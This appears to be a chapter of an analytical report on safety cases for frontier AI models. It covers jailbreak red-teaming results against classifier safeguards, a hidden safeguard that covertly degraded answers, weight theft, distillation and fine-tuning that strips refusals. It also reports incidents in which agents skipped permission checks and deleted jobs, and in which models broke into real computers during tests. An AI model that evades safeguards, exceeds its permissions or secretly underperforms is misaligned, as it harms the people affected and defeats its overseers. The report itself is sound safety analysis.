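When Fable 5 hands a request to Opus 4.8, the safety case uses a control argument, that the classifier keeps Fable 5's dangerous skills away from the user, and an inability argument, that Opus 4.8 can't do enough with the request to cause serious harm. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* states the inability argument without qualification, reporting that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete these high-risk requests.

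Anthropic's measurements support the weaker claim that Opus 4.8 is far worse than Mythos 5 at building exploits, though it can build some, and nearly as good at reproducing known flaws. In one test, models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, with some of the browser's usual defences removed. Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), while Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. Anthropic concludes only that Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks *relative to Opus 4.8*, which was already available to the public.

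A simple formula combines the two arguments. Let *m* be the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses, *a* the strong model's success rate and *b* the weaker model's. A harmful request then succeeds with probability

*m·a + (1 − m)·b.*

With the Firefox figures, a perfect classifier would still leave a success rate of 8.8%. A classifier that missed one request in twenty would raise it to 0.05 × 88.4% + 0.95 × 8.8%, or about 12.8%. These figures are only illustrative, partly because Opus 4.8's own safeguards would stop some requests. But improving the classifier can't bring the risk below the weaker model's level.

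That level can also change. Anthropic's policy is to fall back to its most recent Opus model, and by August biology requests were going to Opus 5. Each time a stronger model becomes the fallback, *b* may rise even if the classifier works as before. The developer then has to make the inability argument again for the new model.

### What the tests before release measured

Anthropic's launch post includes a graph in which Fable 5 makes no progress on a set of cyber tasks, though according to the caption, nobody tried to evade the safeguards. The result supports the claim that the classifiers recognise cyberattacks when a user asks for them openly, but it provides no evidence about users who disguise what they want.

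A block may come late even when nobody tries to evade the classifiers. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building exploits for the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but after an average of 27 turns. The strong model had therefore often worked on the task for some time before the block.

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of jailbreak when testing the safeguards' resistance to attack. A task-specific jailbreak gets the model to complete one cyber task, while a universal jailbreak unblocks most or all of them. Universal jailbreaks are more worrying because an attacker who has one doesn't need to start again for each new task. Most of the tests used tasks that the older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so a failure was evidence that the safeguards had worked rather than that the task was too hard.

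| Test | System under attack | Effort to evade the safeguards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cyber tasks | Fable 5 | None | No progress |
| Single harmful requests from an outside partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
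| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single requests, then some steps of longer attacks |

In its launch post, Anthropic says that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The system card shows that testers spent most of those hours attacking Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards. The classifier was the same, but Anthropic had to train a separate probe because each probe works only with one model's activations. The result is good evidence about the classifier but weaker evidence about the whole system released to the public.

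The private bounty did target Fable 5, but it was small. If its 2,000 submissions had been independent attempts with equal chances of success, zero successes would give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/2,000, or 0.15%, on the true success rate. At that rate, an attacker who could automate 10,000 attempts would expect about fifteen successes. Participants had no API access and couldn't automate their attacks. They also couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic mentions both limits as reasons for caution.

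Its own automated attacker partly fills this gap, because it could rewind and start again. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 behind their ordinary safeguards. This is strong evidence that the new safeguards are much better than the old ones. It is weaker evidence of how well they would stop skilled people, who may find approaches that the automated attacker never tries.

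The UK AI Security Institute's results are the least favourable. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, they had extended it to longer tasks, where it sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack. They could not reliably get a complete long attack, but they were still working on it when Anthropic released the model. The Institute warned against treating the time it had taken as a measure of the safeguards' robustness, because the testing window was short and its methods needed adapting.

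Another tester, Trajectory Labs, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox despite Fable-like safeguards. The firm had developed its approach against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the final one. Two other firms failed to get any of their assigned tasks completed.

The tests fit Anthropic's conclusion that breaking the cyber safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible. The company expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. This is an honest claim for a control argument because it includes a limit on effort. It also makes the argument depend on monitoring, because the aim is to make jailbreaks so slow and expensive that Anthropic detects them before anyone uses them at scale. The formula *s/(s + c)* describes this race between success and detection.

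### A safeguard inside the model

Fable 5 originally had another safeguard, which limited the help it gave with building frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips or systems for the first stage of training. This safeguard didn't block requests or pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic added it because it was worried that its models would speed up other AI developers who might not take matching precautions.

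Anthropic's system card originally described a safeguard that would be invisible to users. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It has since replaced the description, but Willison (2026) quoted the original on his blog.

The description named three possible methods. One was to change the prompt. Another was to use a steering vector, a list of numbers that the developer adds to the model's activations while it runs:

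*a′ = a + λv.*

Here *a* is the original activations, *v* is the direction of the change and *λ* is its strength. The weights stay the same, but the rest of the computation uses the changed activations. The third method was parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which usually trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

A steering vector is a borderline case between interface restriction and capability removal. A classifier that blocks an exploit leaves the model just as able to produce it. A steering vector is closer to removing the ability for as long as it is switched on. During that time, the model might try to design a chip and fail, as one would expect of a model that lacks the skill.

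The safeguard is still best classed as an interface restriction. Anthropic could switch it off for the next request, and anyone with the original weights could run them without the vector or the extra weights. A safety case could use it in a control argument, but not as evidence that the underlying model is incapable. Because the limit was hidden, it could also have misled outside testers, who could not have known from a low score alone whether Fable 5 lacked the skill or Anthropic had suppressed it.

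*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers objected, some of them accusing the company of "secret sabotage". Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 as well. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that it hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust and takes longer to build. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, with fewer false alarms, and ready sooner. But a safeguard that works only while nobody notices it is hard for an outside reviewer to check.

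### The suspension and the return

On 11 June, two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy told US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak of Fable 5. The next day, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a detailed account of what followed the jailbreak report, describes the order as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier AI model.

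The government argued that the jailbreak threatened national security and that Anthropic didn't take it seriously. Officials told Anthropic that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* makes the stronger claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company.

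This position had some merit, because Anthropic itself had treated models of this class as too dangerous for general release until it had strong safeguards. If those safeguards failed, the public would have the model that Anthropic had been withholding. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had no cyber classifier to bypass, so officials seem to have been concerned about the underlying model and who could use it, as well as the jailbreak.

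Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), describing the jailbreak as narrow. It said the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. It also said no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product, no developer could release a frontier model.

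Later testing supported Anthropic's description of the results. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), during Amazon's tests Fable 5 had identified several flaws and in one case produced code showing how to exploit one. Opus 4.8 and two other companies' models could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she said the researchers had obtained the kind of help that defenders need from every AI model.

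The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It doesn't rule out that the same technique could have produced something worse, although Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities. The claim that the jailbreak opened the model's full cyber abilities goes much further, and the reporting attributes the government's case largely to unnamed officials. Moussouris is the only outside expert in these accounts who had read the report, and she had received it from Anthropic.

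The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Sources close to Anthropic say that the government gave it 90 minutes to take the models down and provided no details of the threat, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Anthropic's safety argument assumes that jailbreaks will happen and relies on the company to detect and fix them quickly. If the government is right, the safeguards themselves failed, which is more serious than one narrow jailbreak.

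The government's methods drew criticism too. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the authorities it relied on were not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order had not gone through a review by several agencies and had not needed one, S&P Global (2026) reported in July.

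Press accounts also suggested that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no known method can provide. A regulator could still decide that some abilities are too dangerous to release behind a filter that will sometimes fail. The remedy then is to withhold the model or remove the ability, since demanding a perfect filter has the same effect.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic promised in return to search for security problems, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use. The company had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases.

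That figure applies to one known technique and doesn't measure resistance to unreported ones. It is also a rate per attempt. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, a user who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice, repeated attempts at the same thing are not independent, and they give monitoring more to detect. Anthropic adds that the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The drawback is that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, as Poireault (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

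Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that they found both versions extraordinarily strong, even though the failure of the earlier one had prompted the suspension.

The episode also showed that there was no agreement about which jailbreaks matter. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which creates a safety margin around the harmful ones. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request within this margin or slightly beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unblocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considers all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor.

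It has begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion, given what weaker models could do. A shared scale might have helped in June, but the two sides would still have had to agree on the facts.

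### How long it takes to break a filter

Testers expect to find some way past every filter, so they increasingly measure how much time or money it takes. Perez and Sharma subjected their improved classifiers to over 1,700 hours of attacks. They tested for a universal jailbreak with eight harmful questions, and counted an attack as a full success only if it got answers to all eight that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. No attack met this standard, and their system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Reviewers should take the high bar into account, because an attack that answered seven of the questions would not count as a full success, although an attacker might need only one answer.

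The UK AI Security Institute has measured the trend across several companies' models in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests. The government press release announcing the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the Institute, gives the underlying figures as 10 minutes and 7 hours, six months apart. His team had still broken every system it tested.

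Protection also varied greatly between subjects. Davies reports that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took only ten minutes. A filter that protects well against one danger therefore can't support a general claim that a model is safe from jailbreaks. He also found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (*R²* = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvements to developers' engineering work on safeguards, so a developer can't assume that its next model will be safer because it is smarter.

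Results from 2026 show progress in defending models against jailbreaks, but some safeguards still fail. In February, UK AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to apply it to Fable-like safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, though it had some success with single answers. In May, the Institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In July, FAR.AI compared the cost of getting four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but that breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1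 Pro cost less than $300.

These figures measure the effort needed to find a jailbreak, which is usually greater than the effort needed to use one. If an expert spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak and then publishes it, other people may need only minutes to copy it. The filter then fails against that jailbreak until the developer repairs it, so repair time matters as much as the time needed to find a jailbreak.

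Outside tests also need the developer's cooperation. The LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that the two are still one model, with classifiers added for the public. But Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the UK Institute did not get to test the new model before its release, the first time this has happened with an Anthropic model. The Institute had produced the strongest evidence against Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so a good result for the successor is harder to interpret without the Institute's tests.

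As the model behind a filter becomes more capable, each failure can do more damage, so the filter has to be better to keep the risk the same. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if the safeguards are still unsatisfactory in January.

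## The same weights behind another interface: theft, release and redeployment

A classifier can stop only the requests that pass through it. Someone who can't get an exploit past Fable 5's filters may look instead for a copy of the model that runs without them, or for a different model that has learned the same skill from it. Such models can arise in four main ways: someone steals the weights, a competitor trains a new model on the original's answers, or the developer publishes the weights or puts them to a new use.

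| Route | Who acts | What the developer loses | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | A criminal, an insider or a government | Every restriction outside the weights | No, because the thief can make more copies |
| Distillation | A customer, often under a false name | Control over the abilities that the answers pass on | No, though the developer can stop further collection |
| Open release | The developer | Every restriction outside the weights, for every user | No, once people have downloaded the files |
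| Redeployment | The developer or a business customer | Whichever restrictions the new setting leaves out | Usually, except for harm already done |

### What a thief takes

A model's weights are stored as files. A classifier is stored separately and acts only because the developer's software sends each request to it. A thief who copies the weights therefore leaves behind the classifier, the system prompt, the account checks and the monitoring. Only limits inside the weights, such as those from refusal training and unlearning, remain in the copy.

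Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so anyone who stole the public model would also have the restricted one. A public product also needs more servers than a programme for a few hundred partners. Releasing a model behind a filter therefore probably increases the number of places from which somebody could steal the unfiltered model.

Stealing access to a model is much less serious than stealing its weights. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which gave access to models including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's report, Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. It could do so because the model had never left its servers, whereas cancelling a key has no effect on a copy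 of the weights running on somebody else's machines.

### Which thieves a developer can stop

The claim that a model's weights are secure is incomplete without a description of who might try to take them. The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, published by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. A summary with the same title by Irregular, one co-author's security firm, explains the method. The report identifies 38 ways to attack a developer, grades attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, estimates which attackers could carry out which attacks, and then defines five security levels.

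The talk *Security*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains three of the levels. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs. Level 3 concerns criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 concerns a state that has made the developer a priority target. The speaker says some weights are still on researchers' laptops. Level 5 now has a draft standard, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), but even this requires only security that could "plausibly thwart" the most capable states, whose expertise may be years ahead of anything public.

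Anthropic claims a level well below that. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, it considered it unlikely that anyone would get sustained help with weapons by stealing its weights. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it aims to stop most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. This aim does not cover state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten other groups with comparable resources, or insiders who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights. By August, ai.rud.is reports, the company was saying that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop sophisticated state attackers.

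The 2025 and 2026 statements are compatible, because theft can be unlikely even when the defences would fail, if nobody capable attempts it. But for a control argument, Clymer and colleagues require that the developer keep the weights secure. Against a capable state, Anthropic can offer only the weaker premise that the state will not try, or will not try hard. Neither tests of the model nor audits of the servers can provide much evidence for this prediction about a government's intentions.

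Most of the security measures that Anthropic describes make theft slower and easier to notice. The company limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, which gives monitors time to notice a theft. It says that its weights take up several terabytes. If they took up two terabytes, copying them out would take about 56 hours at 10 megabytes per second, or 23 days at 1 megabyte per second (the size and speeds are invented). A second employee must also approve access to the weights, so one stolen password is not enough. An insider with an accomplice, or an attacker who can disable the monitoring, gets around both measures. The August report lists ten measures of this kind but redacts its caveats on six of them, so outsiders cannot judge how well the measures work together.

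Better filters may make theft more attractive. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes the other ways of extracting its models' abilities. If Anthropic is right, some attackers who can no longer find a jailbreak will try to steal the weights. Lowering P(jailbreak) would then raise P(theft), even though they are separate terms in the earlier breakdown of risk, and part of the improvement would be lost.

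Neither Anthropic's disclosures about these breaches nor the accusations US officials made in 2026 include a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. The contractors took a key but no weights. The officials' accusations mostly concern distillation, although some press reports describe distillation as breaking into networks to extract models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for passing AI trade secrets to two Chinese companies, but trade secrets are not the same as weights. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a skilled thief would try to leave no trace and a victim might have reasons to keep quiet.

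A competitor who learns enough of a developer's trade secrets can build a similar model without the original weights, and that model will have only the restrictions the competitor chooses. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a sequel to the report on weights, points out that such know-how is harder to protect than weights. Weights are files, whereas an insight may be in source code, in messages between colleagues and in people's heads, and a short conversation can pass some of it on.

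### Abilities that leave in the answers

Distillation needs no break-in, because the developer itself sends out what the copier wants. The copier collects pairs of a request *x* and the stronger model's answer *y*, and trains its own model to make those answers more probable. In the simplest version, training adjusts the weaker model's weights to reduce

*L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),*

where *p* is the probability that the weaker model gives to each token of the answer, given the request and the tokens before it. This is ordinary next-token training, except that another model wrote the text. The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially valuable because they show the student how to reach a result as well as the result itself.

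The method is legitimate, and developers use it to make smaller and cheaper models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) objects to doing it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission. The company attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, another 23 million over the same months to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. Much of this traffic came through fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

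These numbers are far larger than a successful campaign seems to need. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and the student model improves on tests of coding, cyberattack or biology. A transcript may contain many exchanges, but even at a hundred per transcript, Alibaba's total would be about 150 times that volume.

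In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made a similar accusation in an advisory about industrial-scale distillation campaigns by AI companies based in China. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the advisory identifies six firms that used the campaigns to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. In a passage that CyberScoop quotes, the agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' strategy for developing AI.

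There is good reason to believe that large-scale distillation happens. Just Security traces similar reports back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. The details are harder to check because outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's account records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. A count of exchanges is also not enough to support the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the firms' strategy. That would require knowing how good the firms' models would have been without the answers from American models.

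### What a distilled copy inherits

A student model trained on a teacher model's answers gets some of the teacher's abilities but not its classifiers, which are separate models. The student might learn to refuse if its training data contained refusals, but its developer can delete those before training. Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model.

Distillation copies abilities incompletely too. In an April 2026 memorandum, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that distilled models do not match the originals' full capabilities. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports his view that foreign developers instead produce similar models at a lower price, and that distillation lets them deliberately remove security protections.

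Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous tasks in biology or cybersecurity even when the answers it was trained on contain little about either subject. Its explanation is that the model acquires general reasoning, which improves its performance on nearly everything. If so, a model might learn to write better exploits from thousands of answers about ordinary programming.

This affects both kinds of limit. A classifier does not protect against theft, but it provides some protection against distillation because the student never receives the answers it blocks. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to collect Fable 5's cyber skills before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, but gave up because the safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which its employees thought had weaker safeguards.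 The classifier protected Fable 5 but did not stop Zhipu from distilling cyber skills from a different model. No classifier can block general reasoning without making the product useless.

Capability removal has the same limitation. A teacher model that cannot write exploits cannot demonstrate them to a student model. But the student may already have learned something about exploits from its own training data, and better general reasoning may let it use that knowledge more effectively.

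Anthropic has therefore also restricted the form of the answers. Users see a summary of the model's reasoning, which is less useful as training data than the full text. To test this defence and a related one, the company trained models on transcripts from its own service and measured how much they improved. The defences clearly reduced the improvement on coding and cyber tasks, but the results for biology were mixed. The report describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around them.

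Distillation also falls outside the earlier breakdown of risk, which counted only copies of one model. A student has different weights, so a developer that wants to include its effects needs another term:

*P(harm) ≤ P(harm through the model) + P(harm through its students).*

Tests of the teacher's filters can lower the estimate of the first term but provide very little evidence about the second. A safety case explicitly limited to one model may reasonably omit the second term, but it should not then include the claim that the developer has kept the *ability* from the public.

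### When everyone has the weights

Open release, like theft, gives other people the weights, so every restriction outside the weights becomes optional for every user. The developer can publish a classifier alongside the model, and a careful business may well use it, but a person who wants an exploit will not install it. The developer can't ban this person, watch for repeated attempts, repair the filter after a jailbreak or withdraw the model when somebody finds a new danger.

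Users can also train away refusals, so the argument for an open release has to be either an inability argument or an argument that the release adds little to what people can already do. Whether a release adds little depends on which models are already available, so this argument can be sound for a second release even if it was not for the first.

Open-weight models are often less capable than the strongest closed ones, but they can still be dangerous. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, gave several of them simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks. They typically performed between the company's mid-range Sonnet models and its Mythos-class models, and many showed worrying capabilities. The commentator at ai.rud.is goes further and considers the freely available GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos 5. He offers this as an opinion, without test results,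 so Anthropic's finding deserves more weight, even though the company has a commercial interest in it.

If the gap closes, filters on closed models will protect less. Suppose an attacker can download a model with 90% of Fable 5's skill at exploits. A perfect classifier on Fable 5 then denies the attacker only the remaining 10%. The classifier works as well as before, and Anthropic can still truthfully report the same test results, but the public is less safe. Distillation can speed this up when a developer publishes the student model's weights. An ability that one company had offered only behind filters could then reach anyone with the hardware to run the student, without any theft from a server.

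### When the owner changes the setting

Redeployment can happen without an attacker. Suppose the broadband company wants its assistant to repair routers as well as discuss them, and gives it a tool that runs short programs on customers' equipment. The weights, the classifier and the instructions stay the same, but an exploit that used to be text on a screen could now do damage as soon as the model wrote it. The company's earlier safety claim described the chat window as configured on 1 December, so it no longer covers the product.

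A developer can also restrict some users more than others, as Anthropic does with its access tiers for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its Claude Gov models go to users with security clearances. Anthropic trains these models to refuse less often on national-security subjects, presumes their capabilities are similar to those of the models they come from, and said in February that it did not monitor how people used them. This may be reasonable for vetted users on accredited networks, but the safety argument then relies on the vetting and gets no support from results from the public product's filters.

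Sometimes a developer removes a restriction without realising it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case. Anthropic introduced blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated the models' answers. According to ai.rud.is, about 50,000 people had access, and only the contracting firms had vetted them. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The classifiers may have worked as tested everywhere else, so better test results would not have revealed the gap.

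Someone other than the owner can also put a new interface in front of a model. Anthropic reports that Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Because the requests went to Anthropic's servers, its classifiers could still check them. But Anthropic's rules about who may use Claude failed, because neither Anthropic nor Moonshot's customers knew whom they were dealing with.

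The least restricted deployment of a model is often inside the company that made it. Anthropic's August report mentions Model 2, an internal system the company has no plans to release. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Customers cannot jailbreak Model 2 because they cannot reach it, but employees use such systems as agents that write and run code near the company's most sensitive resources. In one case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster. Because of some old instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of those deleted a large number of other jobs. The company's monitoring did not cover these agents, and staff found out because the jobs were gone.

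Monitoring inside the company is also uneven. Anthropic's monitors check every completion of one common kind but only 0.2% of some other traffic in which models use tools. If actions in that traffic were sampled independently at that rate, a model would have a 50% chance of being checked at least once after about 350 actions.

Safety testing is a redeployment with fewer restrictions, because testers switch off the filters to measure what the underlying model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models, told that they had no internet access, reached the internet through a misconfigured system and broke into real organisations' computers. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and concluded that the models' recklessness and biased reasoning had contributed, along with the faulty set-up. Isolation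 depends on the setting in which a model runs, so a safety case that assumes isolation can be wrong even if its claims about the model are right.

### Why a finding of inability expires

The same weights can also become more useful as people learn to use them better. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after the first stage of training. These include better prompts, tools such as a web browser, and software that breaks a task into steps or picks the best of several answers. They compared the techniques by estimating how much more computing power in training would have produced the same improvement. If a technique makes a model perform like one trained with *k* times as much compute, its compute-equivalent gain is *k*.

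Most of the techniques in the review had a gain of more than 5 on the relevant benchmark, and some had more than 20. When a technique needed fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The figures are for 2023 models and are long out of date, but the finding explains why a test result can become obsolete while the weights stay the same.

It also suggests a way to estimate how long a finding of inability will last. Suppose that a model fails the proxy tasks and that it would take *M* times as much training compute to pass them. If new techniques multiply the model's effective training compute by *g* each year, the finding expires after

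*T = log M / log g*

years. With a margin of 10 and an annual gain of 3, both invented, the finding would last about 2.1 years. A single new technique with a gain of 5 would immediately cut the margin to 2 and the remaining time to about 7.5 months. These figures give an impression of precision that the method doesn't have. Techniques may not combine well, and a gain on an average benchmark may be much larger or smaller on the dangerous task. A calculator, for example, does a great deal for arithmetic and nothing for translation.

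Recent evidence from cyberattacks suggests that new techniques spread quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out attacks with little human involvement. By September 2026, it had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and public software reproduced much of what they needed. An assessment from late 2025 that assumed only a state could organise such attacks would have been out of date in less than a year. Better models probably explain some of the change, and Anthropic does not separate their effect from that of the software around them. Still, the attackers in these cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Mythos-class models.

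Longer and more frequent use also matters. In Anthropic's four incidents, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a test that stopped after an hour would not have shown how the runs turned out. Rare outcomes are more likely to appear over many runs, and a popular product may run its model millions of times. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested several models on one cyber challenge, for a total of 122 runs. The models were deliberately given internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes of its own model. According to ai.rud.is, the models acted against real targets without authorisation in ten runs. If every run had carried the same risk, a tester who did only ten would have had a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

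To set either a margin or an expiry date, a developer needs tests that can still measure improvement. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Once a model gets nearly everything right, the test can't measure how much better the next one is. Near-perfect scores can't support an inability argument, and without a working measure it is also harder to tell how fast the margins of weaker models are shrinking.

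An expiry date helps only while the developer controls every copy. For a stolen or published model, the margin has to be large enough at the start to cover every improvement people will make for as long as anyone still wants to run it.

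## Erasing a capability after training, and restoring it by fine-tuning

Refusals and knowledge gaps trained into a model's weights remain in a stolen or published copy, but whoever has the copy can train it further. Fine-tuning is therefore the obvious attack on these limits, and also the best test of whether the developer removed a skill or only suppressed it. A little training should restore a suppressed skill, whereas the model has to learn a removed one again.

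The amount of fine-tuning needed to restore a skill is therefore one sign of whether the developer removed it, but the content of the fine-tuning data can be stronger evidence. If knowledge returns after training on text that doesn't contain it, the model can't have learned it from that text, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

### How quickly refusals disappeared

Researchers first applied this test to refusal training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the model's refusals, though less. That year, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the refusals of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, for under $200. These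 sums are too small to teach a model chemistry or programming, so those skills must have survived the refusal training.

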